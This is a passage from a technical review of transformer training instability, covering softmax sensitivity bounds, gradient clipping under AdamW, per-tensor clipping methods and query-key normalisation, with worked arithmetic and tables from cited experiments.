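Sadashivaiah and colleagues give a stronger explanation for the Merck run. They write that softmax's local Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with the size of the logits, and cite earlier theory in support. Their formal version is an upper bound:

local Lipschitz constant of softmax ≤ C exp(largest absolute logit)

This upper bound is correct, but it doesn't show that anything grows. The exponential is 485 million for a logit of 20 and has about 100 million digits for the run's final max logit of 230 million, but the true constant is at most 1/2 in both cases. The Jacobian's norm approaches zero when attention concentrates on a single token, although the group writes that the norm becomes large when attention concentrates.

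*Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux, 2021), which the Merck group cites, does contain an exponential bound. If no logit exceeds α in absolute value, the Frobenius norm of a square attention matrix is at most exp(α). This bounds the attention weights, not their derivatives. The norm also never exceeds √N for N tokens. For 8,192 tokens that limit is about 90, which is lower than the exponential bound once α exceeds about 4.5.

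The strongest support for the claim comes from derivatives with respect to the token vectors, which include the queries and keys as well as softmax. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give two upper bounds for these. Let R be the largest length of a token vector and M = ‖W_QᵀW_K‖R²/√dₕ, which is a ceiling on the logits. For a sequence of n tokens, the Lipschitz constant is at most

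√3 ‖W_V‖ √(M²(4n + 1) + n)

and, for any length,

‖W_V‖ (1 + 3M) exp(2M)

Both bounds hold at once, so the smaller one is the effective limit. For 8,192 tokens, in multiples of ‖W_V‖, they are:

| Ceiling on the logits, M | Bound for this length | Bound for any length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 30 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 350,000 |
| 20 | 6,300 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100 | 31,000 | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |

At a fixed sequence length, sensitivity can therefore grow at most linearly with M once M is large. Castin and colleagues prove that sensitivity can grow exponentially in R², but only if the number of tokens also grows exponentially. In their example, one token is alone and all the others are in a single distant cluster. The sequence is just long enough for the exponential factor to equal √n, so the growth comes from the extra tokens.

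For trained GPT-2 and BERT models, the exponent in the required length is at least about 200, so the sequence would need roughly 10⁸⁷ tokens or more. Castin and colleagues call the exponential bound too pessimistic in practice and recommend the bound for a fixed sequence length instead.

Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, repeat the exponential result without mentioning this condition on length, which may have helped the stronger claim spread. They caution that the result describes the worst case and that typical sensitivity is probably much lower for both softmax and sigmoid attention. The exact Jacobian norms they computed for both were well below the theoretical bounds. Their bound for sigmoid attention also grows with the square of the input size, so replacing softmax doesn't remove every source of growth.

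Castin and colleagues also studied the case where token vectors keep growing but the sequence length n stays fixed. For almost every input, sensitivity eventually stops rising and settles at no more than about √n ‖W_V‖. By then softmax has saturated, and the input affects the output only through the values. The exceptions are inputs with exact ties for the largest logit. Inputs close to a tie must grow much further before their sensitivity settles, as in the two-key example.

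Their measurements on real text concern sequence length rather than logit size. In two BERT models and an untrained GPT-2, sensitivity grew roughly as the fourth root of sequence length, for sequences of up to 100 tokens. For inputs designed to produce high sensitivity, it grew as the square root, which is the worst-case rate.

In the Merck run, the gradient doesn't appear to have grown exponentially with the logits. The max logit grew by a factor of about 11 million and the gradient norm by a factor of 16,000, but exponential growth would have produced a far larger gradient. The comparison is rough because the logit comes from one layer and the gradient from the whole network.

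### Growth across layers

Gradients can explode in a deep network even when each layer amplifies them only moderately. Dasoulas and colleagues note that the Lipschitz constant of a stack of attention layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. When they trained a 20-layer graph attention network, its attention gradients reached about 10⁸ within 100 epochs. Dividing the attention scores by a measure of the input size kept the gradients stable.

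That network computes its scores differently from a transformer, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Transformers also have skip connections, which let gradients bypass each attention step. Still, if the effects of the Merck model's 12 layers multiplied, each layer would need to amplify gradients only about 2.2 times more than before to produce the 16,000-fold rise. Sadashivaiah and colleagues report the gradient norm only for the whole network, so the rise could have built up across the layers or begun in one of them.

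## What gradient clipping prevents and why a run may not recover

AdamW divides each weight's gradient by the recent size of that weight's gradients before updating the weight. The damage from an exploding gradient therefore depends on how large it is compared with earlier gradients, which is also why clipping matters.

### Scaling every gradient alike

*CreditFilter* (2026) proves that multiplying every gradient since the start of a run by a constant k leaves Adam's update unchanged when ε is zero. The running mean and the root of the running mean of squares are both multiplied by k, so k cancels when Adam divides one by the other. When ε is not zero, the scaling has the same effect as dividing ε by k.

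The optimizer's ε only matters if the gradients are tiny. In the Merck model, a gradient of norm 1 spread evenly over 160 million weights gives each weight about 0.00008, which is about 8,000 times the run's ε of 10⁻⁸. Wortsman and colleagues saw ε take effect in a model with 4.8 billion weights, where gradients in the first feed-forward layer shrank to about 10⁻⁸ and the updates shrank with them. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss.

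In the stress test by Sadashivaiah and colleagues, gradient norms were roughly 10 to 100 before the failure, so clipping at a threshold of 1 would have reduced the gradient at practically every step.

When clipping rescales the gradient at every step, all gradients end up with the same norm. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) describes this normalisation as equivalent to clipping, up to a constant factor in the learning rate. AdamW largely cancels any constant scaling of the gradients, so dividing every gradient by 100 would have changed little by itself.

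Clipping has its lasting effect on the relative sizes of the gradients. With gradients clipped to a norm of 1, a batch with a gradient norm of 200 would have had no more influence than one with a norm of 50. At the height of the explosion, a gradient of norm 1.6 million would have been scaled down to a norm of 1 before it reached AdamW.

### One unclipped spike

Suppose a weight's gradient has a size of 1 at every step except one, when it is 10,000. With the Merck settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, AdamW responds as follows:

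1. The running mean takes in a tenth of the spike, or 1,000. The mean of squares takes in a thousandth of 10,000², or 100,000, whose square root is about 316. The weight moves by 1,000 / 316, or about 3.2 learning rates.
2. The spike's share of the running mean then falls by 10% per step, so the weight keeps moving in the same direction. The movement adds up to about 32 learning rates.
3. After about 65 steps, the running mean is back to its ordinary size, but the mean of squares has hardly fallen. Ordinary gradients now move the weight about 300 times less than usual.
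4. The spike's share of the mean of squares falls by only 0.1% per step. It takes ln(100,000) / 0.001, or about 11,500 steps, to fall to 1, the ordinary level. Updates are then back to about 70% of their usual size.

The slowdown eases gradually, and updates are still 26 times too small after 5,000 steps. With a lower β₂, the spike moves the weight less, and its effect on AdamW's second-moment estimate fades much sooner.

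| | No clipping, β₂ = 0.999 | No clipping, β₂ = 0.95 | Spike clipped to ordinary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total movement from the spike, in learning rates | 32 | 6 | 1 |
| Later updates too small by a factor of | 300 | 2,200 | 1 |
| Steps until the spike's share of the mean of squares is back to 1 | 11,500 | 300 | 0 |

AdamW also limits each step without any clipping. Patitucci and Mokhtari (2026), in *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients*, give a bound for the case where β₂ is greater than β₁²:

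|update| ≤ (1 − β₁) / ( √(1 − β₂) · √(1 − β₁²/β₂) )

Before weight decay, AdamW's update to a weight is at most about 7.3 times the learning rate for β₂ = 0.999 and 1.2 times for β₂ = 0.95. In the Merck run, no gradient, however large, could have moved a weight by much more than 0.0007 in one step. The bound fails if β₂ is below β₁², which is 0.81 here. After a gradient spike, the denominator of the update then shrinks faster than the running mean of the gradients, so a mean that is still large can be divided by a small number.

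A lasting increase in gradient size does less harm than its magnitude suggests. *CreditFilter* gives a formula for the update size after a gradient suddenly becomes k times larger but keeps its sign. For k = 10,000 and the Merck settings, the update peaks at about 6.6 times its usual size after a dozen steps, then falls to 3.2 times after 100 steps and 1.3 after 1,000. AdamW adjusts to larger gradients within about 1,000 steps but needs more than 10,000 to readjust when they return to their earlier size.

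### Why one spike does not explain the Merck run

At a learning rate of 0.0001, 32 times the learning rate is 0.0032. If every weight in a head's query and key matrices moved that far in perfect alignment, the resulting logit would be about 48, ignoring the starting weights, whereas the run's max logit reached 230 million.

A single spike doesn't explain the timing either. The Merck gradient norm rose 16,000-fold, and the effect of one spike of that size on AdamW's running averages would take about 12,500 steps to fade. The run continued for about 24,400 steps after the break, so the model should have had time to start learning again.

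Repeated spikes could have kept the updates between them small for longer. If the gradient spiked to 10,000 times its usual size every 1,000 steps, each spike would move the weights by about 25 times the learning rate. All the ordinary gradients between two spikes would together move them by at most about 3 times the learning rate. The spikes would then largely determine how the weights changed, and ordinary batches could do little to repair the damage.

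Weight decay could not have reversed the logit growth in time. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, decay removes one part in 100,000 of each weight per step, so it would have shrunk the weights by only about 22% over the rest of the run. Even if decay were the only change to the query and key matrices, a logit of 230 million would need about 800,000 steps to return to 20. Gradients would do little to speed this up, because saturated attention passes back very little gradient.

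These calculations are only illustrative, because real gradients vary in size and sign and the Merck group did not report AdamW's running means. They suggest that stale running means and enlarged weights both hinder recovery. Resetting the optimiser would clear the running means but leave the weights enlarged.

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried such a reset in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*. In a GPT-2 model, they reproduced the rounding failure that Qiu and Yao had traced to flash attention, and tested ways to rescue runs that were starting to fail. Rolling a run back and resetting the optimiser led to another collapse, and cutting the learning rate tenfold did not prevent divergence. Normalising the queries and keys from the first warning onwards kept training stable.

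The failure also occurred with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which keeps no running mean of squared gradients, so a stale running mean was not necessary for the collapse. However, the rounding fault remained active after the rollback, so the result may not apply to runs where a single bad batch triggered the collapse.

### Divergence despite clipping

All the runs that collapsed in Xie and colleagues' experiments used gradient clipping. Wortsman and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Hajra also saw runs diverge despite clipping at a threshold of 1.

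Those experiments did not compare the failing runs with unclipped versions, so clipping may have delayed some of the failures, but it did not prevent them.

This is partly because AdamW rescales the gradients, so clipping them by a constant factor would leave its steps, and therefore the growth of the logits, almost unchanged. The earlier calculation, in which 100 perfectly aligned steps gave a logit of 470, did not depend on the size of the gradients.

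Xie and colleagues tested the effects of a gradient error's size and direction separately. They added a controlled error to the gradient calculation, modelled on the rounding error in flash attention. Training collapsed on all five seeds with the original error and on all three seeds with half of it. When they scrambled the error's signs but kept its size, none of four runs collapsed. The error caused collapse by pointing in the same direction step after step, and clipping does not change a gradient's direction.

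They also changed the updates themselves, this time in models with coarsely rounded weight gradients:

| Change to each update | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| Shrunk, with its direction unchanged | 4 of 4, after 9,000 to 11,600 steps |
| Component along the three strongest directions of W_Q and W_K removed, size restored | 0 of 4, through 15,900 steps |
| Same amount removed from other directions, size restored | 2 of 4, through 15,900 steps |

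The largest singular value of W_Q stayed between 11 and 15 when the three strongest directions were removed, but reached 237 to 491 in the runs where other directions were removed. When one of those configurations ran on a longer schedule, all four new seeds collapsed. This is strong evidence that a few directions in the query and key weights caused the failure, at least for persistent rounding errors in models of this kind.

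Some failures also begin before the gradient is large enough to clip. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) describes collapses in image models trained without labels. Each began with an update with an ordinary gradient norm, and a term in the loss then amplified the change within a few steps.

The LeJEPA experiments instead limited the size of Adam's step to twice the median of recent steps. This prevented collapse on two datasets whose best gradient-clipping thresholds differed tenfold. Steps are easier to limit than gradients because their size varies less. In normal training, the 99th percentile of step size was at most 1.5 times the median, compared with 4.5 to 33 times for the gradient norm.

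Adam can produce spikes by itself. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports spikes on simple quadratic functions, even at very small learning rates. Adam divides its updates by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and when the spikes came, this denominator was nearly proportional to the learning rate. This suggests that spikes start once shrinking gradients have made the denominator too small for the learning rate. Clipping can't prevent that, because it only acts on large gradients.

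### Explosions in one part of the network

Global clipping limits the norm of the whole gradient, so it can fail to control a spike in a small part of the network. Suppose the gradient is normally spread evenly over the Merck model's 160 million weights, then explodes in a single head's query and key matrices, which hold about 98,000. Clipping scales the whole gradient back to its usual norm, but nearly all of it is in those two matrices, so each of their weights receives about 40 times its usual gradient.

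By the same arithmetic, those weights still move by about 25 times the learning rate, compared with 32 times without clipping. But clipping does prevent the long slowdown, because later updates are only 1.6 times too small rather than 300 times.

When one head's gradient explodes and clipping scales down the whole gradient, every other weight gets almost no gradient at that step. Missing one step is harmless, but if that head's gradient stayed 10,000 times too large, the rest of the network would get gradients about 250 times too small, because the head's matrices normally account for about a fortieth of the total gradient norm. AdamW would need about 11,000 steps to adjust to the smaller gradients.

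In *Reactive Optimizers* (2026), an AI agent adjusted the optimiser during training of an image-generating transformer. The agent logged 18 gradient spikes and traced 17 of them to the module that encodes the time step of the generation process. It then gave each tensor (a weight matrix or vector) its own clipping threshold, so that a spike in this module no longer reduced the updates to the rest of the model.

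Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGC*, tested this approach on language models. For each tensor i, they keep a running mean γ of its gradient norm and clip the gradient g when its norm exceeds that mean by more than 4%:

if ‖gₜ,ᵢ‖ > 1.04 γₜ₋₁,ᵢ, rescale gₜ,ᵢ to norm 1.04 γₜ₋₁,ᵢ

γₜ,ᵢ = 0.99 γₜ₋₁,ᵢ + 0.01 ‖gₜ,ᵢ‖, using the clipped gradient

The method uses ordinary global clipping for the first 100 steps, when gradients are large and falling quickly. A step counted as a spike if its loss was at least ten standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000 steps.

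| Model | Training steps | Spikes, global clipping at 1 | Spikes, *AdaGC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 9,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19,000 | 54 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8×1B | 36,000 | 52 | 0 |
| ERNIE 10B-A1.4B | 21,000 | 2 | 0 |

The consistent drop is good evidence that local thresholds prevent spikes that a global one does not. An ablation supports using a separate threshold for each tensor, since one spike remained with a single adaptive threshold for the whole network. Fixed thresholds for each tensor also reduced the spikes but noticeably slowed learning.

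These experiments are about loss spikes, though, not permanent divergence caused by growing logits. Qwen3-1.7B had the most spikes under global clipping even though it normalises its queries and keys, so something other than growing logits probably caused most of its spikes.

The Mixtral runs also support the arithmetic on β₂. Spikes recurred at β₂ = 0.999 despite global clipping, and lowering β₂ to 0.95 reduced them. In other tests, raising β₂ or lowering ε was enough to trigger spikes even with global clipping.

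The evidence that AdaGC improves the final model is weaker. Average accuracy for Llama-2 7B rose from 49.7% to 51.0% on a set of standard tests. But Wang and colleagues chose the method's two constants by comparing 12 combinations on such tests, where scores ranged from 48.9% to 51.0%. Choosing the best one may have exaggerated the gain.

*AdaGC* is also poorly suited to slow failures. If a tensor's gradient always exceeds its threshold, the threshold rises by 0.04% per step, which allows a 10,000-fold increase in about 23,000 steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of weakness and give the example of rounding errors in flash attention, which build up gradually and so may never stand out from the recent average.

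*SPAM* (2025) protects AdamW's running means more directly by resetting both at regular intervals, then warming the learning rate up again over 150 steps. It also clips gradients that are very large relative to the running mean of squared gradients. Resetting every 500 steps would prevent a spike from slowing training for thousands of steps. But in Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-2 7B, SPAM scored 48.9%, slightly below ordinary global clipping.

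*Training nGPT* (2026) describes an optional limit on how much one gradient can raise the running mean of a weight's squared gradients. For example, if the mean could at most double in one step and β₂ = 0.999, a gradient could be at most about 32 times its recent root-mean-square size. Later updates would be too small by a factor of at most 1.4.

### Training with and without clipping

In *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design*, Yang, Gholami and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without gradient clipping. Their transformer has about 10.5 million weights and predicts airflow over aircraft wings.

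| Clipping | Peak learning rate | Error in predicted surface pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.180% |
| None | 0.0001 | 0.193% |
| Norm of 1 | 0.001 | 0.136% |
| Norm of 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.123% |
| Norm of 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.129% |
| Threshold from a moving average | 0.001 | 0.245% |

The unclipped model still learned, so removing clipping does not always make a transformer diverge. Clipping at 0.5 reduced its error by about a third, while a lower learning rate without clipping did not help. The moving-average threshold did worse than no clipping, in contrast to the results for *AdaGC*. The details of an adaptive rule evidently matter. Yang and colleagues did not report attention logits.

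Clipping matters more with SGD, which does not divide gradients by their recent size. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) trained a 130-million-parameter language model with two kinds of clipping, one on each layer's update and one on each vocabulary entry in the output layer. Training diverged at a learning rate of 1 with only the layer clip and at 5 with only the output clip. With both, it worked at a learning rate of 100 and reached a loss of 3.24, close to Adam's 3.11. For most of training, the layer clip affected no layers and the output clip affected fewer than 100 of the 32,000 entries, so clipping can determine whether a run diverges even if it changes few updates.

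No published study appears to compare a large language model trained with and without clipping. A useful smaller test would be to repeat Merck's softmax run on 8,192 tokens with a clipping threshold of 1. If the logits still grew but the loss stayed low, clipping would have prevented the damage without removing its cause. If the logits also stayed small, gradient spikes must have helped enlarge them in the original run.

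On current evidence, clipping acts at the last link of the proposed chain, between gradient explosion and divergence. It limits how much a sudden explosion changes the weights and AdamW's running means, but it does not directly limit the logits. Limiting the logits may also reduce gradient spikes. In a 400-million-weight model, *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) kept the max logit lower and had fewer large spikes in the gradient norm than QK-Clip, which shrinks query and key weights rather than gradients.

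## Normalising queries and keys

QK-norm rescales every query and key to a standard length before taking their dot product, so longer vectors no longer produce larger logits. The query and key matrices can still grow, and so can the learned gains that most versions apply after the rescaling.

### Formulas and bounds

L2 normalisation divides each vector by its length:

q̂ = q / ‖q‖, k̂ = k / ‖k‖, z = g (q̂ · k̂)

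Normalising queries and keys to unit length makes their dot product the cosine of the angle between them, which lies between −1 and 1. The logit is this cosine multiplied by a learned scale g, so it cannot exceed g.

RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries instead and gives each entry its own learned gain γ:

q̂ = γ_Q ⊙ q / √(mean of qᵢ² + ε)

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Before the gains, the vector has length √dₕ, or 8 for a head with 64 entries. The gains can stretch it by at most the largest of them. After the usual division by √dₕ, this gives

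|z| ≤ √dₕ · max|γ_Q| · max|γ_K|

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which leaves the length at √dₕ and the bound unchanged. A learned bias β, if included, can lengthen the vector by up to ‖β‖. Rotary position embeddings rotate the vectors without changing their length, so the bounds still hold.

| Version, for dₕ = 64 | Largest logit, gains of 1 | Largest logit, gains of 3 |
|---|---|---|
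| L2 with one scale g | 1 | 3 |
| RMSNorm | 8 | 72 |
| LayerNorm without bias | 8 | 72 |

Papers also differ in how they scale the result. *nGPT* (2024) applies L2 normalisation and then a learned scale to both vectors. It notes that the dot product of two normalised vectors has an expected variance of 1/dₕ, whereas the original transformer's scaling assumed dₕ. Multiplying by √dₕ instead of dividing by it restores a variance of 1 and gives the same bound as RMSNorm. *IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a 430-million-parameter language model that uses RMSNorm, a single gain and no division by √dₕ. With 64 entries per vector, its logits could reach 64 at a gain of 1 and 192 at a gain of 3. Gains reported in different papers are therefore hard to compare without the formulas.

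A bound on the logits can also be too tight to let a query focus on one key. If one key points in the same direction as the query and 8,191 others point in random directions, L2 normalisation with a scale of 1 gives the matching key about 0.03% of the attention. RMSNorm gives it about 18% with gains of 1, and 99% with gains of 1.4.

### How fast the gains can grow

The gains are trained weights, so the bound changes as they do. AdamW moves each gain by roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, if every gain rose at every step, the gains would go from 1 to 3 in 20,000 steps, and the bound would go from 8 to 72.

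This is still far slower than growth without normalisation, where each entry of a query adds up changes to 768 weights.

| Perfectly aligned steps, Merck dimensions | Logit without QK-norm | Bound with RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 470 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 steps | 47,000 | 9.7 |
| Whole 80,000-step schedule | 265 million | 578 |

Gains do not always rise during training. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained 26-million-parameter transformers whose gains started at 2.0 and fell. But the bound depends on the largest gain, so it can rise even when the average gain falls. If 63 of 64 gains fell from 2 to 1 and the last rose from 2 to 4, for both queries and keys, the average would nearly halve while the bound rose from 32 to 128.

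### From translation to large vision models

The method began as a way to improve translation. Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, wanted to stop softmax from saturating arbitrarily, and suspected that large dot products kept attention heads from learning more diffuse patterns. They used the L2 version and started the scale at

g₀ = log₂(L² − L)

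where L is a sequence length that 97.5% of the training sequences do not exceed. Their values of L were 72 to 79 tokens, which gives a scale of about 12.5. For 8,192 tokens the same rule would give 26.

"Query-Key Normalization for Transformers" tested QK-norm on five language pairs with little training data and reported an average gain of 0.928 BLEU. Galician to English, which had only 10,000 training examples, gained 2.20 points, almost half of the total improvement. The other pairs gained between 0.45 and 0.68. The model also replaced the baseline's simplified normalisation with ordinary LayerNorm, so QK-norm may not account for all of the improvement. These experiments did not examine divergence.

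The method became a remedy for divergence when Djolonga and colleagues used it to stabilise their 8-billion-parameter vision model. They took the idea of applying LayerNorm to queries and keys from unpublished work by Justin Gilmer and others. Their LayerNorms had no bias and did not subtract the mean, which makes them equivalent to RMSNorm. The final 22-billion-parameter model trained for 177,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.001, the same rate at which the 8-billion-parameter model had diverged without normalisation. The queries and keys in each of its heads have 128 entries, so gains of 1 would limit its logits to about 11, whereas the logits in the failed run exceeded 50,000.

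Wortsman and colleagues then measured how much higher the learning rate can be with QK-norm. A language model with QK-norm and 1.2 billion weights trained at a peak rate of 0.3, a thousand times the lowest rate in their sweep. The runs that diverged without QK-norm also used gradient clipping, so clipping does not explain the difference.

The larger models still needed a long warm-up at that learning rate. QK-norm also did not prevent a separate failure in which the model's output logits drift to very negative values late in training. Preventing that drift required weight decay or an extra penalty in the loss.

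In one comparison, normalising each head separately worked better than normalising the whole width at once, possibly because it bounds the logits more tightly. When all 768 entries of a query or key are normalised together, the vector has length √768, and nearly all of that length could fall in one head. With gains of 1, that head's logits could approach 96, whereas normalising each head separately limits them to 8.

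### Normalisation against other remedies

Rybakov and colleagues compared QK-norm with other remedies in their 830-million-parameter model at learning rates of 0.006, 0.008, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Every method failed at 0.08. They then trained the most stable models on 200 billion tokens at an ordinary learning rate of 0.0003 and measured perplexity, with a margin of error of 0.1.

| Method | Highest rate that converged | Perplexity at 0.0003 |
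|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 11.19 |
| Halving every logit | 0.008 | |
| Clipping the softmax output | 0.008 | |
| σReparam on all linear layers | 0.02 | |
| LayerScale, a learned factor on each block's output | 0.02 | |
| Soft-capping at 50 | 0.04 | 11.24 |
| QK-norm | 0.04 | 10.84 |
| QK-norm, plus normalised attention and feed-forward outputs | 0.04 | 10.87 |
| QK-norm and soft-capping at 50 | 0.06 | 11.00 |
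| Normalised queries, keys and values, with no normalisation before them | 0.06 | 10.85 |

Soft-capping passes the logits through a scaled tanh so that they cannot exceed a set value. Used alone, it allowed training at the same learning rate as QK-norm, but it did not improve perplexity at the ordinary rate, where the plain model was already stable. QK-norm's lower perplexity at that rate probably comes from something other than preventing very large logits.

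Soft-capping should have little effect on a model that already uses QK-norm. This model has 64 entries per head, so with gains of 1 and no bias its logits could not exceed 8, and a cap of 50 would reduce a logit of 8 only to 7.93. The cap could matter only if the gains had grown to around 2.5. Either they did grow that much at these extreme learning rates, or the extra step from 0.04 to 0.06 was luck, and with only one seed, luck can't be ruled out.

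Grigorev also found that QK-norm helped when training was already stable. In a 70-million-parameter test model, it lowered the training loss from 3.247 to 3.227, the largest improvement among four architectural changes that Grigorev tested individually.

### What token lengths are good for

QK-norm removes differences in length between queries and between keys, and its gains don't restore them because all tokens in a head share the same gains. A query's length therefore no longer controls how sharply it attends, and a key's length no longer makes its token more prominent. Attention can still be spread out if a query points away from all the keys.

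*QUEST* keeps half of this freedom by normalising only the keys and dropping the division by √dₕ:

z = q · k̂, so |z| ≤ ‖q‖

The logits have no fixed bound because the queries can grow, but the size of the key weights no longer matters. With the Merck dimensions and a layer-normalised input, the bound is 28 times the spectral norm of W_Q.

The following accuracies are from small vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, averaged over three runs.

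| What is normalised | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.6% |
| Keys only (*QUEST*) | 73.4% |
| Queries only | 72.7% |
| Both, one scale per head | 72.5% |
| Both, one gain per entry, shared by all heads | 71.6% |
| Both, one gain per entry and head | 71.9% |

Normalising both vectors lowered accuracy by up to one percentage point in a model small enough to train without normalisation. In two larger vision transformers, training crashed with standard attention but not with QK-norm or *QUEST*. *QUEST* scored 79.7% against 79.0% for QK-norm in one and 74.9% against 72.5% in the other. *QUEST* retains most of QK-norm's stability, at least at these sizes.

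The evidence from language models is less clear. In one comparison in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), key-only normalisation did worse than QK-norm. The perplexities below are for text from the same collection of Wikipedia articles, but they are comparable only within a column because the two groups trained on different data.

| | *QUEST*, 90M weights | Tao and colleagues, 190M weights |
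|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 28.85 | 122.77 |
| QK-norm | 28.62 | 111.77 |
| Normalised keys only | 28.48 | 116.07 |

Tao and colleagues also checked whether trained models use the lengths of their keys. They shuffled key lengths among tokens at the same position in different sequences, keeping the directions unchanged. This raised the loss of a standard 190-million-parameter model by 0.188 and that of a QK-norm model by 0.00012. Standard attention evidently relies on key length. But the QK-norm model had the lower loss before the shuffle, so it must encode the necessary information in another way.

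In their larger models, validation loss with QK-norm was 0.09 lower than with standard attention at 190 million weights and 0.02 lower at 370 million. The losses were level at 760 million and 1 billion, and QK-norm was 0.01 worse at 7 billion. Standard attention completed training at every size, so these runs show how QK-norm affects loss when training succeeds but provide little evidence about its effect on stability.

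The same paper proposes a replacement, QK-MAP, which feeds the queries and keys with sines and cosines of the token vector:

Φ(x) = [cos(xW + b), sin(xW + b)], q = Φ(x)W_Q, k = Φ(x)W_K

Because cos² + sin² = 1, Φ always has the same length, while its direction changes with the size of x. QK-MAP had the lowest loss at all five model sizes, with a margin of 0.03 on validation text at 7 billion weights. It is less convincing as a remedy for logit growth. Layer normalisation already holds the input to standard attention at a length of about √d, and Φ in its basic form has length √(d/2), so the ceiling on the logits falls by half but still rises with the product of the query and key weights. Nobody has tested QK-MAP at learning rates where standard attention diverges.

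### Long contexts

A fixed limit on the logits matters more as sequences get longer, because a matching token has to outweigh more competitors. In the earlier example, with RMSNorm gains of 1.4, a perfect match got 99% of the attention among 8,192 tokens. With the same gains, it gets about 88% among 131,072 tokens and a little under half among a million. This dilution also occurs in standard attention with fixed weights, but there an individual query can have a large enough norm to compensate.

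There is little direct evidence that QK-norm causes harm. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports that Cohere dropped it from its model Tiny Aya because it could interact badly with long-context behaviour. He attributes this explanation to one of the developers and gives no measurements.

Tao and colleagues hid relevant sentences in distracting text and measured how strongly attention favoured them. With one relevant sentence, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.238 with QK-norm and 0.272 with standard attention. With three, the scores were almost equal, at 0.415 and 0.418. However, the prompts were about 600 tokens long, short by current standards, and weaker attention to a sentence does not necessarily mean a worse answer.

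Given this arithmetic, a simple countermeasure is to let the scale grow with sequence length. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* uses one learned coefficient per head to do this in a model that reads tables of very different sizes. Henry and colleagues had already based the scale's starting value on sequence length, but only on the lengths in the training data.

### Multi-head latent attention and the cost of QK-norm

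Some language models use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory when generating text. For each past token the model stores a short vector c and never the full key, cW. It can do so because the matrix can move to the query's side:

q · (cW) = (qWᵀ) · c

QK-norm seems to conflict with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which avoids computing full keys at inference, because normalising a key appears to require the key itself. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) calls QK-norm inappropriate for MLA for this or a similar reason, and proposes limiting how fast the logits can change instead.

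*QK-Normed MLA*, by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Ant Group, shows that the obstacle lies in the implementation. If S is the root mean square of the full key, then

q · (γ ⊙ cW / S) = ((q ⊙ γ)Wᵀ) · c / S

The gains γ are the same for every token, so the model can multiply them into the query. Only S depends on the past token, and it is a single number for each group of heads that share keys. When a token arrives, the model computes its full key once, stores 1/S and discards the key. The logits match those of ordinary QK-norm, apart from rounding.

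In a benchmark on a layer as wide as DeepSeek-V3's, the extra numbers added 2 MB to a 72 MB store. Generating a token took 0.95% to 1.87% longer for contexts of 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

The group then trained two 400-million-parameter MLA models on 100 billion tokens, using Muon. One used QK-norm, and the other used QK-Clip, which acted whenever a head's max logit passed 100. The QK-norm model had the lower loss throughout. Its accuracy on eight tasks averaged 46.33%, compared with 44.75% for the QK-Clip model, and it did better on seven of them. At ten times the learning rate, the QK-Clip run broke down at step 884, after its max logit grew rapidly, while the QK-norm run kept learning.

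This is the closest comparison so far between the two remedies, and it favours QK-norm. However, it covers only one model size and one clipping threshold, and it has no run with neither remedy, so it is unclear how much QK-Clip helped. A remedy that leaves small logits unchanged may also compare better in a larger model, because QK-norm's advantage over plain attention disappeared as model size increased in Tao and colleagues' experiments.

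QK-norm slows training more than it slows generation. *Controlling changes to attention logits* reports that training was about 10% faster without the two normalisations in each attention block, in 5,000-step runs on a single model design. The normalisations involve little arithmetic compared with the matrix products around them, so much of the extra time is probably spent moving data, and how much depends on the code. For this reason, Grigorev built the normalisation into the attention code.

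Improving stability can also make training faster. NVIDIA's researchers had to train an earlier design in 32-bit arithmetic because long runs became unstable. After adding QK-norm and changing how they scaled the logits, they could switch to BF16, and a run of 100,000 steps took 5.08 hours instead of 6.95.

### Gains that kept growing

QK-norm did not stop the logit growth in either the NVIDIA or the MLA experiments. In the 400-million-parameter MLA run, the max logit rose more and more slowly, then levelled off. *QK-Normed MLA* attributes the rise to the learned gains, the only part of the formula that can still increase the logits without limit.

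The growth was more troublesome in a development run of the NVIDIA model, which multiplied learned gains for queries and keys by a further learned scale for each entry of the query. In the first layer of the part that compares table rows, these gains and scales kept growing while the loss stayed almost flat, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed the problem. The gradient norm rose only later.

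The researchers suspect a feedback loop. Spread-out attention averages many values that partly cancel, so sharper attention produces a larger output. If the larger output lowers the loss, training raises the scales again. When they normalised the output of attention, training became stable but accuracy fell in short tests.

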